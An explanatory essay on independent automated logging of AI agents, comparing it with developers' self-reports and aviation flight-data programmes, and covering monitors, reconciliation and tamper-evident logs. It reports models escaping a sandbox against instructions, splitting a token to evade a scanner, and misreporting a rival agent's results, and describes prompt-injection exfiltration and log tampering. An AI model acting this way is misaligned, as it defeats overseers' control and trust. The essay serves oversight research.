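# Independent automated logging of AI systems beside developers' own reports

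## Independent logs and developers' own reports

The companies that develop AI systems publish accounts of how those systems behave, and outsiders mostly have to take these accounts on trust. An independent log is a second source. It is an automatic record of what a system did that the developer does not make, hold or interpret alone. People read the log alongside the developer's account, not in place of it, much as airlines collect automatic flight data alongside voluntary reports from their crews.

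One 2026 incident was recorded both independently and by the developer. OpenAI described it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on 20 July 2026. OpenAI was testing an internal model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results on the code-hosting site GitHub as a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then opened pull request #287. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but closing it did not delete it, and several contestants had already read it and used the method in their own entries.

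GitHub's record and OpenAI's post overlap very little. A pull request shows a time, an account name, the proposed code and any discussion. It has no field for the instruction to use Slack or the hour spent on the sandbox, which we know about only from OpenAI's post. That post gives no date for the pull request, but an outside page helps narrow it down. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published by the AI company Prime Intellect on 14 May, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 had set a speedrun record of 2,930 steps. OpenAI's footnote lists a 2,930-step record among six later records that cite #287. If both accounts are right, the pull request was public at least nine weeks before OpenAI explained how it came to be posted. This inference relies on OpenAI's footnote, because Prime Intellect does not mention #287, though it thanks the people behind many other pull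 requests.

### Agents, transcripts and self-reports

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, 2024) defines an AI agent as an AI system that can pursue goals in the world under limited supervision. Its examples were web searches and calendar entries. OpenAI now describes models that may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. The basic loop is the same in both cases. The model receives text and writes an output, which may be a command to a tool such as a search engine or a code terminal. The tool's result comes back as new input, and the model continues.

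A log is any automatic record of this activity. The fullest kind is a transcript, which is the complete record of one agent's run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and any reasoning the model wrote down. Chan expects logs of memory and reasoning to help explain why an agent malfunctioned, and logs of tool use to help identify its effects on other people. He adds that logs are useful even when somebody is watching in real time, because harmful behaviour may only become recognisable long after it occurred.

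In a second case from OpenAI's post, a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the complete string never passed through the scanner. If only a list of blocked commands had been kept, it would have shown the first attempt but not the second. The transcript contained both attempts and the model's explicit remarks, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

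A self-report is a developer's own account of its system's behaviour, and it can take several forms. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer assesses how dangerous its systems are and whether its precautions are sufficient. An incident report describes a particular failure, as OpenAI's July post does. Regulatory filings, such as the crash reports from makers of automated vehicles, go to an authority and are often required by law.

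Developers write all of these reports and choose the contents of most of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers can rarely tell from public information what the precise conditions of a test were, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. They do not think publishing more would solve this by itself, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because other industries have a poor record when companies end up "checking their own homework".

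### Four questions about independence

Calling a log "independent" can refer to who makes the record, who holds it, who can read it, or who decides what to publish. These can be different parties within a single arrangement, as the following four examples show.

| Arrangement | Who makes the record | Who holds it | Who can read it | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal monitor | Developer | Developer | Developer's staff | Developer |
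| Cloud provider's record | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, and the developer in part | Cloud provider, within its contract and the law |
| Affected third party's server log | Third party | Third party | Third party, and anyone it admits | Third party |
| Outside assessor reading the developer's transcripts | Developer | Developer | Developer and assessor | Both, by contract, with much influence for the developer |

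The monitor that OpenAI built after these incidents may well be good, but its output is not an independent log. It belongs in the top row of the table, where every cell contains the developer. The monitor reviews the whole session instead of single actions, and it can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the ones they missed "were all judged to be low-severity". In one missed case, a model connected to its owner's other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to connect to other OpenAI employees' machines. An outsider might grade that more severely, but outsiders can't regrade the cases because OpenAI did the grading itself and published no counts or transcripts.

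Chan suggests that cloud providers, which rent out the computers agents run on, could track especially large uses of computing power and investigate whether they correspond to worrying uses of agents. This would matter most where people run agents themselves, because there is no deployer (a company that runs agents for users) to keep a log. However, a provider that only rents out machines can measure how much computing a customer uses and when, which doesn't show what an agent did with it. A developer that runs its own data centres also has no outside provider to keep the record.

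Third parties do better on all four questions. A bank, a website or a code host receives the agent's requests directly and can filter them immediately or store them for a later investigation. GitHub was in this position with #287, and so was Hugging Face, the model-hosting company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. However, these logs contain little context. A bank records the payment but not the task that led to it, and may not even know that the customer was a machine. Chan therefore proposes agent identifiers, such as a unique ID that the deployer would send to the bank with each transaction. Without some such identifier, a third party can have an accurate record of an event and not know which developer's report to compare it with.

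An outside assessor who reads the developer's transcripts has the opposite problem, because the record is rich but the developer made it. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which depend in part on how far the auditor has to rely on the company's information, and place the best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but they consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An assessor at the lower levels can catch a developer misreading its own transcripts, but would find it much harder to detect that the developer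 had left some out. Embedded assessors, who work inside the company with agreed access to its models, records or staff, still face this difficulty.

### Flight data and crew reports

Aviation offers the most developed model for keeping automated records alongside people's own reports. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), published by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives guidance for voluntary programmes in which airlines collect and analyse data from routine flights. Onboard recorders store measurements such as speed, position and rate of descent, in some cases more than 2,000 of them. The airline retrieves the recording and uses software to compare the values with limits it has set. Most terms used in monitoring AI systems have a counterpart in these programmes.

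A trigger is the condition that makes a monitor save or send a record. The FAA's example is a descent of more than 1,000 feet per minute on approach to landing. The airline's software searches the existing recording for such events after the flight. An AI monitor can also apply its trigger while the agent is running and save only the records around each triggering event. In that case, the choice of trigger determines which records can be looked up later.

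A snapshot is the limited stretch of record that a monitor saves around a trigger or at a sampled moment. The FAA uses the word for the sampled kind, meaning the value of one measurement at a fixed point in every flight, whether or not anything went wrong. Airlines need these routine values as a baseline, because records of only the alarming moments don't show what an ordinary flight looks like or how rare those moments are.

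A false trigger is a saved or flagged record that turns out on review to contain nothing reportable. For example, a pilot lines up with one runway and then, as planned, switches to the parallel one. The software flags a large deviation from the radio beam that marks the first runway's centreline, although the instruments were accurate and the landing was normal. (The FAA provides a separate check for faulty sensors.) A team from the airline and, where there is one, the pilots' group reviews the flagged events to remove such cases. With OpenAI's internal monitor, the user does this and can let a paused session continue if the alarm was false.

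Coverage is the share of a system's activity that the monitor can see. An airline can define events only for quantities that its aircraft measure, and the FAA warns that the quality of a programme depends directly on how many quantities are measured. A coverage gap is whatever the monitor cannot see or is not set to save. The scanner that looked for complete tokens had a gap of the second kind. Prime Intellect found another gap in its speedrun experiment, where Anthropic's Claude reported on the progress of two competing agents, one also Claude and the other OpenAI's Codex. The monitoring agent gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps, although the files contained a run at 2,949. Codex had not committed that run to the project's version history, and the monitoring agent left it out although nobody had told it to count only committed runs. Even a complete log is of limited help if an interested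 party summarises it. Prime Intellect had the impression, which it asks readers to take lightly, that Claude tended to overvalue its own work and undervalue Codex's.

More complete logging leaves users with less privacy, because an agent's log can reveal a great deal about its user. Chan suggests that in some cases it may be enough to record that an agent used a certain tool, without the exact inputs and outputs. Such an entry would show that an event took place, but very little about what happened in it.

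The other half of the aviation model is the crew's own account. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes schemes under which pilots, mechanics and other staff report safety problems voluntarily. A committee of one airline management representative, one representative of the employees' group or union and one FAA inspector reviews each report. It can investigate and interview people. The FAA says that flight data provide "objective safety information that is not otherwise obtainable", and that the crews' reports yield safety data "much of which would otherwise be unobtainable". These claims are compatible because the two sources provide different information. A recorder measures a steep descent to the foot, and a pilot can explain that a late instruction from the control tower caused it, or describe a misunderstanding in the cockpit that the instruments did not register.

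Airlines can combine flight data with crews' own accounts. The initial processing of the flight data hides the crew's identity, but for a limited time a gatekeeper, normally a member of the pilots' association, can recover it and ask the crew about an event that the data leave unclear. Across the industry, Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes analysts who query pooled flight data and written reports together. The equivalent for AI systems is reconciliation, which means matching log entries with self-reported events and investigating those that appear in only one of the two. An event found only in the log may be a false trigger, or something the developer missed or chose not to report, while an event found only in the report points to a gap in the log's coverage.

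The FAA obtained this cooperation by agreeing to limit how it uses and discloses the data. Under its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), airlines in approved programmes send the regulator aggregate flight data, and the regulator promises not to use the data in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also keeps the data the FAA receives confidential. On the four questions, this arrangement is a good deal less independent than its reputation suggests, because the airline makes and holds the detailed record, pilots help to read it, the regulator works largely from aggregates, and almost none of the data reaches outsiders.

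In aviation, the pilot who files a report and the airline that holds the flight data are different parties whose interests sometimes conflict, and the pilots' association has a say in how the airline uses the data. An AI developer's internal monitoring lacks this safeguard. If the developer also writes the incident report, the monitoring records and the report come from the same company, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is complete.

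## How an external monitor records and transmits an AI system's actions

Making a second record of what an AI agent did requires a recorder between the model and the outside world. The recorder saves part of what passes through and sends it to a reviewer, who compares it with the developer's account. Security researchers and companies that run agents have published designs for most of these steps, usually to help operators debug or protect their own systems. The same equipment produces an independent log only if someone other than the developer controls it or receives the data before the developer can edit them.

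### Where the recorder sits

The model interface, where prompts go in and responses come out, provides the most information. As Chan and his co-authors point out, the deployer can record everything there because it runs the system, although it may choose not to in order to protect users' privacy. This record includes most of a transcript, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but not what a tool did after the model called it. If the model uses a tool to run a script, the record contains the command and any text the script returned, but not the files the script opened.

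The tool gateway is the software that carries requests from the model to its tools and returns the results. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a recorder designed at Oracle for this gateway. When engineers build the agent's environment, they wrap each tool server in a small program that copies every request and response to a separate file. The agent cannot distinguish the wrapper from the original server, and it has no permission to change the file. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when it sent a request for Ashburn. The gateway record exposes this error, but it omits anything the agent does without a wrapped tool. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, also warn that a malicious add-on can replace a trusted tool with another program.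 The log could then show the trusted tool's name even though the other program ran.

An operating-system recorder is harder to bypass because every program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), an application's own log may miss the actions of scripts the agent writes for itself, compiled programs, and child processes that lack logging. Vispute and Kadam capture some of these actions with a trap that logs each shell command before it runs and a watcher that records changes to files.

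*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the operating-system record with the model's text. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. One program records when the agent, or any process descended from it, starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection. Another copies the agent's traffic with the model while the encryption library handles it as plain text. AgentSight then links the two streams by checking which process started which, what happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether a filename, address or command from the response reappears in a request to the kernel. The tool slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9% on three coding tasks, each run three times with and without it.

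Timing is an uncertain way to link the model's text to operating-system records, and several agents working at once on a busy machine could cause false matches. *AgentLoupe* (2026) recognises and labels the agent's exchanges with the model inside the kernel, which should make the link less dependent on timing. Operating-system records are hard to interpret without the model's text, since an agent writing a data-analysis script produces much the same events as an agent writing malware. The plain-text probe would miss traffic that a program encrypts with an unfamiliar library. Whoever administers the machine can also switch the recorder off, and if the developer owns the machine, that administrator is on the developer's staff.

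A network recorder can run outside the agent's machine. *NovaFabric* (2026) lists what crossed the network, and to which endpoint, first among the questions that follow an incident. Most traffic is encrypted, so a recorder that only observes the connection captures addresses, times and volumes. To record the contents, the operator has to route the traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, and the proxy's log will then include passwords and private messages. Neither method records actions that stay on the machine, such as deleting a file.

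Cloud providers see only the amount and timing of a customer's computing, but Chan and his co-authors suggest that a provider could ask a customer running a large deployment of agents to prove that it has logging or similar measures in place. A reviewer could also use the provider's figures to check some of a developer's statements about training. Suppose a developer says it trained a model on 1,000 chips for 30 days, which is 720,000 chip-hours. If the provider billed 1.4 million chip-hours that month, the statement may still be true, because the rest may have gone to failed experiments or serving customers, but the reviewer could ask the developer to account for the difference. If the provider billed only 500,000, either the statement is wrong or the developer also used other machines.

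A logger built into the chips could in principle also store a fingerprint of the model in memory at intervals. An inspector could compare this with the model the developer had submitted for testing to check whether the company was running the same one. The inspector would need attestation that the chip itself had produced the fingerprint. The fingerprint would not show what an agent did, so compute records are more useful for checking claims about training and scale than for checking incident reports.

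The log kept by an affected service, such as a bank or a code host, needs an agent identifier to link it to a developer. Chan's full paper describes three choices in designing an identifier: which outputs carry it, who can read it, and whether it names a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. For a request to a website, the identifier could be a line in the header. It could also point to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model and its test results, the agent's own tools, permissions and goals, and its user, developer and deployer. A regulator with complaints about a financial scam could then match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

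Services could refuse agents that carry no identifier, but an agent can get around this by using the ordinary website as a person would. Chan and his co-authors discuss tests to detect this and proof of human identity for high-risk actions, but concede that agents might forge or steal identity documents. Agents that people run on their own machines are an even harder problem, because there may be no log to match. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and classed system logging as absent from three and partly implemented in the fourth. In many such agents, the model, tools and file access run at the same level of privilege, so an agent that goes wrong may be able to access any log that exists.

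### What to save, and when

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal about what to record, based on what an investigator needs to find out. It divides the causes of an incident into system factors, such as flawed training data; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page; and cognitive errors, such as misreading an instruction. The user's prompt mainly helps identify contextual factors, and the change log for a new model version mainly helps identify system factors. The model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and basic metadata such as timestamps help identify all three.

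The main case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories explain what could happen, but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the output, along with documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

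Ezell and colleagues say the incident report itself should contain redacted logs, the exact model and system version, and a description of the tools involved. They say the developer or deployer should keep the remaining material, including the complete inputs and outputs of each component and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, and give it to investigators on request. They note that even a full activity log can omit relevant facts. For example, screenshots of a browser session may not show that the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

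*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), by contrast, excludes the model's reasoning. Its schema binds eight fields to each event, including the action the model proposed, the verdict of any automatic policy check, the identity of any human who approved the action, and the chain of delegation if another agent requested it. The paper argues that reasoning varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. But they cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's reasoning contained its plan to cheat by skipping tests, which would have been harder to establish from a record of actions alone. A reasonable compromise is to leave reasoning out of the snapshot sent to an outside party and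 require the developer to keep it for an investigator.

A recorder can save everything, a random sample, or only the records around a trigger.

| Method | Storage | Privacy | Events it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | Largest | Holds the activity of every user | Those outside its coverage, and those deleted before anyone looks |
| Random sampling | In proportion to the sample | Holds the activity of a few users, mostly innocent | Most rare events |
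| Event trigger | Usually small, but grows with false triggers | Holds mainly flagged activity | Anything the trigger does not describe, and causes that lie before the saved window |

Storage is often a weaker constraint than it seems. Vispute and Kadam give a preliminary estimate that the full saved states of a ten-step investigation take about 560 kilobytes, compared with 25 to 130 kilobytes for their own structured record. At the larger size, a million such runs a day would produce about 17 terabytes a month, a modest amount for a company operating at that scale. Longer runs and screenshots would increase the figure considerably. For text, privacy is usually a better reason than storage to save less.

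Random sampling often misses rare events. If a recorder saves 1% of runs, an event that occurs in only one run has a 1% chance of being recorded, and a behaviour must occur in 299 runs for the recorder to have a 95% chance of saving at least one example. Sampling is still useful because it can capture things that nobody thought to define as a trigger. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also recommends sampling important but uncommon categories at a higher rate, such as conversations about mental health crises, which might make up only 5% of the total.

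A trigger works only if somebody has described the event in advance. Dubois and colleagues give the example of agents that refused to carry out parts of a cybersecurity test. A simple scanner that searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals, but a manual check found others that were worded differently. A second language model can scan more flexibly, but it will also make errors.

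Chan and his co-authors distinguish real-time monitoring from logging because a monitor can examine every action and keep almost nothing, much as a messaging service can delete an abusive message without storing the conversation. They expect monitoring to work best for violations of clear rules, such as using a forbidden tool or leaking sensitive data. A monitor could also respond to thresholds, such as a large payment or an unusual number of sub-agents (agents started by the first one). Some harms only become apparent across many agents. If agents collude on prices, each one's prices may look ordinary while their movements are suspiciously correlated, and a recorder attached to a single agent cannot detect that correlation.

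These methods work better in combination. A recorder could hold the last few steps of every run in a temporary buffer, save them permanently when a trigger fires, and also save a small random sample to check the triggers. Dubois and colleagues suggest that reading about five turns on either side of an interesting moment can be more useful than reading the whole transcript. The recorder can supply the earlier turns only if it was already holding them when the trigger fired.

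### Sending and reviewing the snapshot

In Vispute and Kadam's design, the recorders write to a directory that the agent can read but not modify, and the host machine collects the files when the session ends. For larger deployments, they propose a continuous stream in which each record is labelled with its investigation so that software can reassemble the records. Streaming is safer for an outside reviewer because files left on the machine until the end of a session can be lost in a crash or tampered with by anyone who administers the machine.

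*Agent Flight Recorder* writes each event in a standard byte format before calculating its hash, a short digital fingerprint, so that two parties with the same event will get the same hash. Linked hashes can then show whether someone has altered the log, but not whether the recorder was running. The receiver also needs to distinguish a day with no events from a broken recorder, which it could do if the recorder numbered its snapshots and sent a regular signal when there was nothing to report.

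Software will usually do the first review. AgentSight passes the linked events to a second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, which returns an explanation and a confidence score. This makes the volume of events manageable, but the review can seem more independent than it is. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that a model's assessment carries less independent information when the model shares a substrate with the system under review. Two models from the same developer may overlook the same things, so an outsider who uses a developer's model to review that developer's agents gives up some independence.

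A person has to make the final decision and needs enough access to interpret the snapshot. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers start hosting embedded assessors now, and that these assessors work continuously, with the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments. Their work would include examining the developer's internal monitoring of agents, and they could refer serious concerns to government bodies if other channels failed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the related option of legally requiring developers to host audit teams comparable to the compliance monitors in finance. Regulators could do the work themselves, but Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise.

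### One request from trigger to reconciliation

Suppose a developer uses an agent internally, with access to the web and a terminal. An employee asks it to download and build an open-source program. The agent follows the project's instructions to a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server, described as a necessary build step. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Zheng and colleagues carried out this attack as a test. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 linked ones, which its second model flagged as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. The rules, snapshot and reports that follow are invented to show the remaining steps.

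The recorder's trigger is a connection to any address outside an approved list within one minute of the agent, or a program it started, opening a protected file. When the trigger fires, the recorder saves and sends this snapshot:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Run 4471, coding agent 12, model version 3.2 |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:10 UTC |
| Task | Download and build the program |
| Action the model proposed | Run a "build check" command |
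| Policy check | Allowed under the rule for build commands |
| Human approval | None |
| Operating-system record | Agent started a shell; the shell opened the account file and connected to an unlisted address |
| Result | 2 kilobytes sent; the server confirmed receipt |
| Context | Five turns before and after, with account names redacted |

This looked like a build command at the tool gateway, and the policy check allowed it. The operating-system record contains the file and the address but doesn't show that the agent was supposed to be building a program. The snapshot is useful because it contains both kinds of information.

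An embedded assessor opens it and first checks whether the trigger was false. The address is not a new mirror of an approved download site, and the employee did not ask for the transfer in an earlier turn, so the assessor classes the event as an unauthorised request that succeeded. The five saved turns do not include the web page, which the agent had read eight turns earlier, so the assessor has to ask the developer for the full transcript to find out why the agent acted as it did.

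The next step is reconciliation, and Vispute and Kadam's design offers a procedure to adapt. Their software checks that every intercepted action appears in the agent's own account and that every action in the account was intercepted. It then checks that the tool names and inputs match, and gives the run a fidelity score between 0 and 1. It classes an action missing from the account as hidden, and an entry with no matching action as fabricated. Vispute and Kadam have yet to report results from a full evaluation. Their software compares the agent's account with records from its operator's own recorders, so a perfect score would not show that the developer's public report was accurate.

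Matching a log with a developer's report takes more judgment, because one incident in the report can cover many events in the log. Here, 37 linked events make up one incident. The assessor and the developer need to agree in advance on how to group events and which kinds to report, or they will argue about definitions afterwards. The assessor can then search the developer's next report for an incident with the same run number or, failing that, the same model version, date and type of action.

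If both records include the incident, the assessor compares the details. For instance, the developer might describe an "attempted" transfer when the snapshot shows that the server confirmed receipt. This can be an honest error, since the developer's staff may have looked only at the gateway, but it makes the incident seem less serious than it was, and the developer should correct it.

An incident may appear only in the log because the developer's report is not yet due, the event falls below the agreed threshold, or the developer included it in a total for a whole class of events. The developer's own monitoring may also have missed the event, or its staff may have known and left it out. An assessor cannot distinguish these last two cases from the log alone, and would have to ask when the staff first learned of the event and check the answer against internal messages or alerts.

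Suppose the report describes a similar transfer on 9 March, but the log has no matching entry. The agent may have run on a machine without a recorder, or waited two minutes between opening the file and making the connection, so the trigger never fired. The snapshot may not have arrived, or the developer may have given the wrong date. The assessor traces the run and extends the coverage or rewrites the trigger. Such cases are valuable because the developer's report has in effect tested the outside monitor. If an incident is in neither record, reconciliation will not find it, and someone else will have to notice the harm.

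### Privacy and trade secrets

Logging intrudes more on privacy as agents take over more of people's activities. Chan and his co-authors point out that agents may be easier to watch than humans because so much of the activity passes through a few deployers. They add that if a handful of compute providers monitored all their customers, this would come close to monitoring much of society. Developers also object that system prompts, reasoning and the code around a model can be trade secrets.

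The usual first answer is to redact sensitive material. Ezell and colleagues would let incident reports omit it and keep, for example, the tool outputs that reveal nothing about the user. In the worked example, redaction removes little that the reviewer needs, because the reviewer must know which file left the machine but not the names in it. In other cases, the sensitive material is itself the evidence. For example, an assessor could not judge whether an agent had leaked a confidential contract if the developer had blacked out the contract.

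Restricting access avoids this difficulty by keeping the full record and limiting who can read it. Chan and his co-authors distinguish three levels of detail (aggregate statistics, records without names and identifiable records) and three kinds of access (reading everything, running approved searches and requesting specific records for a stated reason). A third-party adjudicator could approve requests for records that identify a user. They cite a precedent in finance, where the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifiable information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine their accounts across brokers. For trade secrets, Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators work on the developer's premises or through a specially built interface. The public then has to trust a small group of readers, so Ezell and colleagues also call for partial release of incident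 data or regular reports on trends.

Keeping logs for a short time limits how much data can be leaked or misused. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation begins. They recommend a longer period from the start for agents in risky settings, such as those that make purchases or financial decisions.

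This scheme works only if somebody notices the problem before the default period expires. OpenAI's pull request on the NanoGPT speedrun was apparently public for at least nine weeks before the company explained it, so an outside log with a 30-day limit would have deleted the run before there was a report to compare it with. Records meant for checking a developer's reports have to be kept for longer than the developer takes to publish them. A monitor can do this without storing every user's activity by deleting ordinary records quickly and keeping the triggered snapshots until someone has had time to check the developer's next report.

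## Showing that a log has not been altered

Keeping a log until the developer publishes its report helps only if nobody can rewrite the log in the meantime. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents write their logs to a simple text file, which malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. In their tests, an attacker who could only send messages to the agent tampered with the log files of three agents out of four. They counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so the result shows that tampering is possible but not how reliably it works.

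The simplest remedy is an append-only file, which accepts new entries at the end but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Linux has a setting for this, and Pirch and colleagues recommend append-only or tamper-evident storage that only the agent's runtime (the software that runs the model and its tools) can write to. This should prevent an agent or add-on with ordinary permissions from tampering with the log, but the machine's administrator can still turn the setting off, edit the file and turn the setting back on. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that if an operator runs an append-only log within its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

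### Hash chains

A hash chain exposes changes instead of preventing them. The recorder calculates the hash of each entry and copies it into the next one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents are allowed to do, the hash of entry number i is

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, entryᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. The formula combines the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents, so a change to any of them produces a different hash. Here is an invented log with three entries and the hashes shortened to three characters:

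| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opened the customer list | 000 | 4a1 |
| 2 | Agent sent the list to an outside address | 4a1 | 9c7 |
| 3 | Agent ended the session | 9c7 | e52 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Agent saved the list in a local folder". The new text doesn't match the hash 9c7, so the forger replaces that hash with the correct one, say 3d8. But entry 3 still contains 9c7, and anyone who recalculates the chain from the beginning will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also leave a gap in the numbering. The checking routine in aiAuthZ reports where the first break occurs and which of these problems caused it.

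Private data can also be deleted without breaking a hash chain. After a set period, aiAuthZ erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints and the decisions recorded with them, so the chain still passes the check. A developer could therefore delete users' text after 30 days and still show how many events occurred and in what order, but an investigator could no longer read the deleted text.

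The chain has a weak point at its end, because no later entry contains the last entry's hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion of the final event.

The forger can continue past entry 2, which is a more serious problem. If they put 3d8 into entry 3 and recalculate its hash as b06, the false log passes every check. The *Agent Flight Recorder* prototype needed about 48 microseconds to record an event. At that speed, someone could rebuild a chain of 100,000 events in about five seconds.

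Digital signatures make it harder for anyone without the signing key to alter a log undetected. They also let a third party confirm who issued a record. But a developer that holds its own signing key can alter the log, rebuild the hash chain and sign it again. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks the protection of records on four levels (none, append-only, hash-chained and signed) and reports that only two of the approaches it surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

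### Depositing the latest hash with an outside party

Once someone else has the chain's latest hash, the operator can't rebuild the chain unnoticed. Suppose the operator sends e52 to an auditor, who stores it and records when it arrived. That hash depends on entry 3, which contains the hash of entry 2, and so on back to the beginning. If the operator later rewrites entry 2 and rebuilds the chain, the final hash becomes b06, which doesn't match the auditor's copy. The auditor can detect this even if they hadn't seen any of the log's contents when the hash arrived.

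A deposit also stops the operator from showing different histories to different people. Each version can be a valid chain, so someone who sees only one cannot tell that others exist. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, the chain alone exposed none of ten such forks. The full system, which includes outside deposits, exposed all ten. It also exposed every edit, deletion and reordering, and raised no false alarms.

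*Agent Flight Recorder* deposits one hash for each batch of events. It computes this hash with a Merkle tree, hashing the events in pairs and then the results in pairs until one value remains. The operator can then prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying about seven intermediate hashes, without disclosing the other 99 events. This is useful when a developer objects that the rest of the log contains trade secrets.

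The prototype makes its deposits on a public blockchain. Its designers measured the computation on a test network and projected that, in batches of 100, logging 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a secondary network or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They justify the blockchain as a way to handle disputes between parties who have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. Where an intermediary exists, they accept that a timestamping service or a public register of hashes may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain adds little for an AI developer that has a regulator or an embedded assessor, because the developer can send the hash to them instead.

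The operator can still rewrite anything it recorded since the last deposit. At one event per second, that covers up to 100 seconds of records for batches of 100 and about 17 minutes for batches of 1,000. If the operator deletes the log itself, the deposited hash proves that a log existed but cannot restore it, so for an independent log the outside party should hold a copy of the records, encrypted if necessary, as well as the hashes.

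*Agent Flight Recorder* is a working prototype, but its designers tested it mostly on workloads they generated and attacks they planted themselves. They also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, 38 events in total, but only to measure the recorder's speed.

### The logbook and the sealed recorder

A hash chain protects an entry only from the moment the recorder writes it. If a developer has replaced the approved recorder with one that omits certain actions, the chain will still pass every check. Hardware attestation addresses this by giving outsiders evidence about which software produced the log. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes a version with three steps:

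1. Measurement: as the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software it loads and adds the result to a register in a Trusted Platform Module, a dedicated security chip. The register's final value depends on every component and on the order in which the machine loaded them.
2. Signature: an outside appraiser sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, using a key it holds. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old signature.
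3. Independent appraisal: the appraiser checks the signature and compares the register with the value that the approved software should produce. Statements from the manufacturer help establish that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The appraiser then passes the result to whoever has to decide whether to trust the log.

Sokolov connects this procedure to the log by adding the hash of the logged outcome to the data the chip signs, so the operator can't reuse a valid signature from one action for another.

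Sokolov compares the agent's signed record to a logbook that the crew write themselves, and the attestation to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The signed record contains the action, the person or rule that authorised it, the inputs and the outcome. The attestation provides evidence about the machine and software on which the agent ran. Each action gets a separate verdict from each source. For example, the signed record may show a properly authorised action while the chip's measurement differs from the approved value. This could happen if the developer said it was running an audited version of a model but had loaded another.

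The comparison makes attestation look stronger than it is. An aircraft's recorder measures the flight itself, whereas Sokolov's chip measures the software that keeps the log. The chip has no separate information about which emails the agent sent or which commands it ran. If a fault in the approved software makes it miss some commands, the attestation will still succeed.

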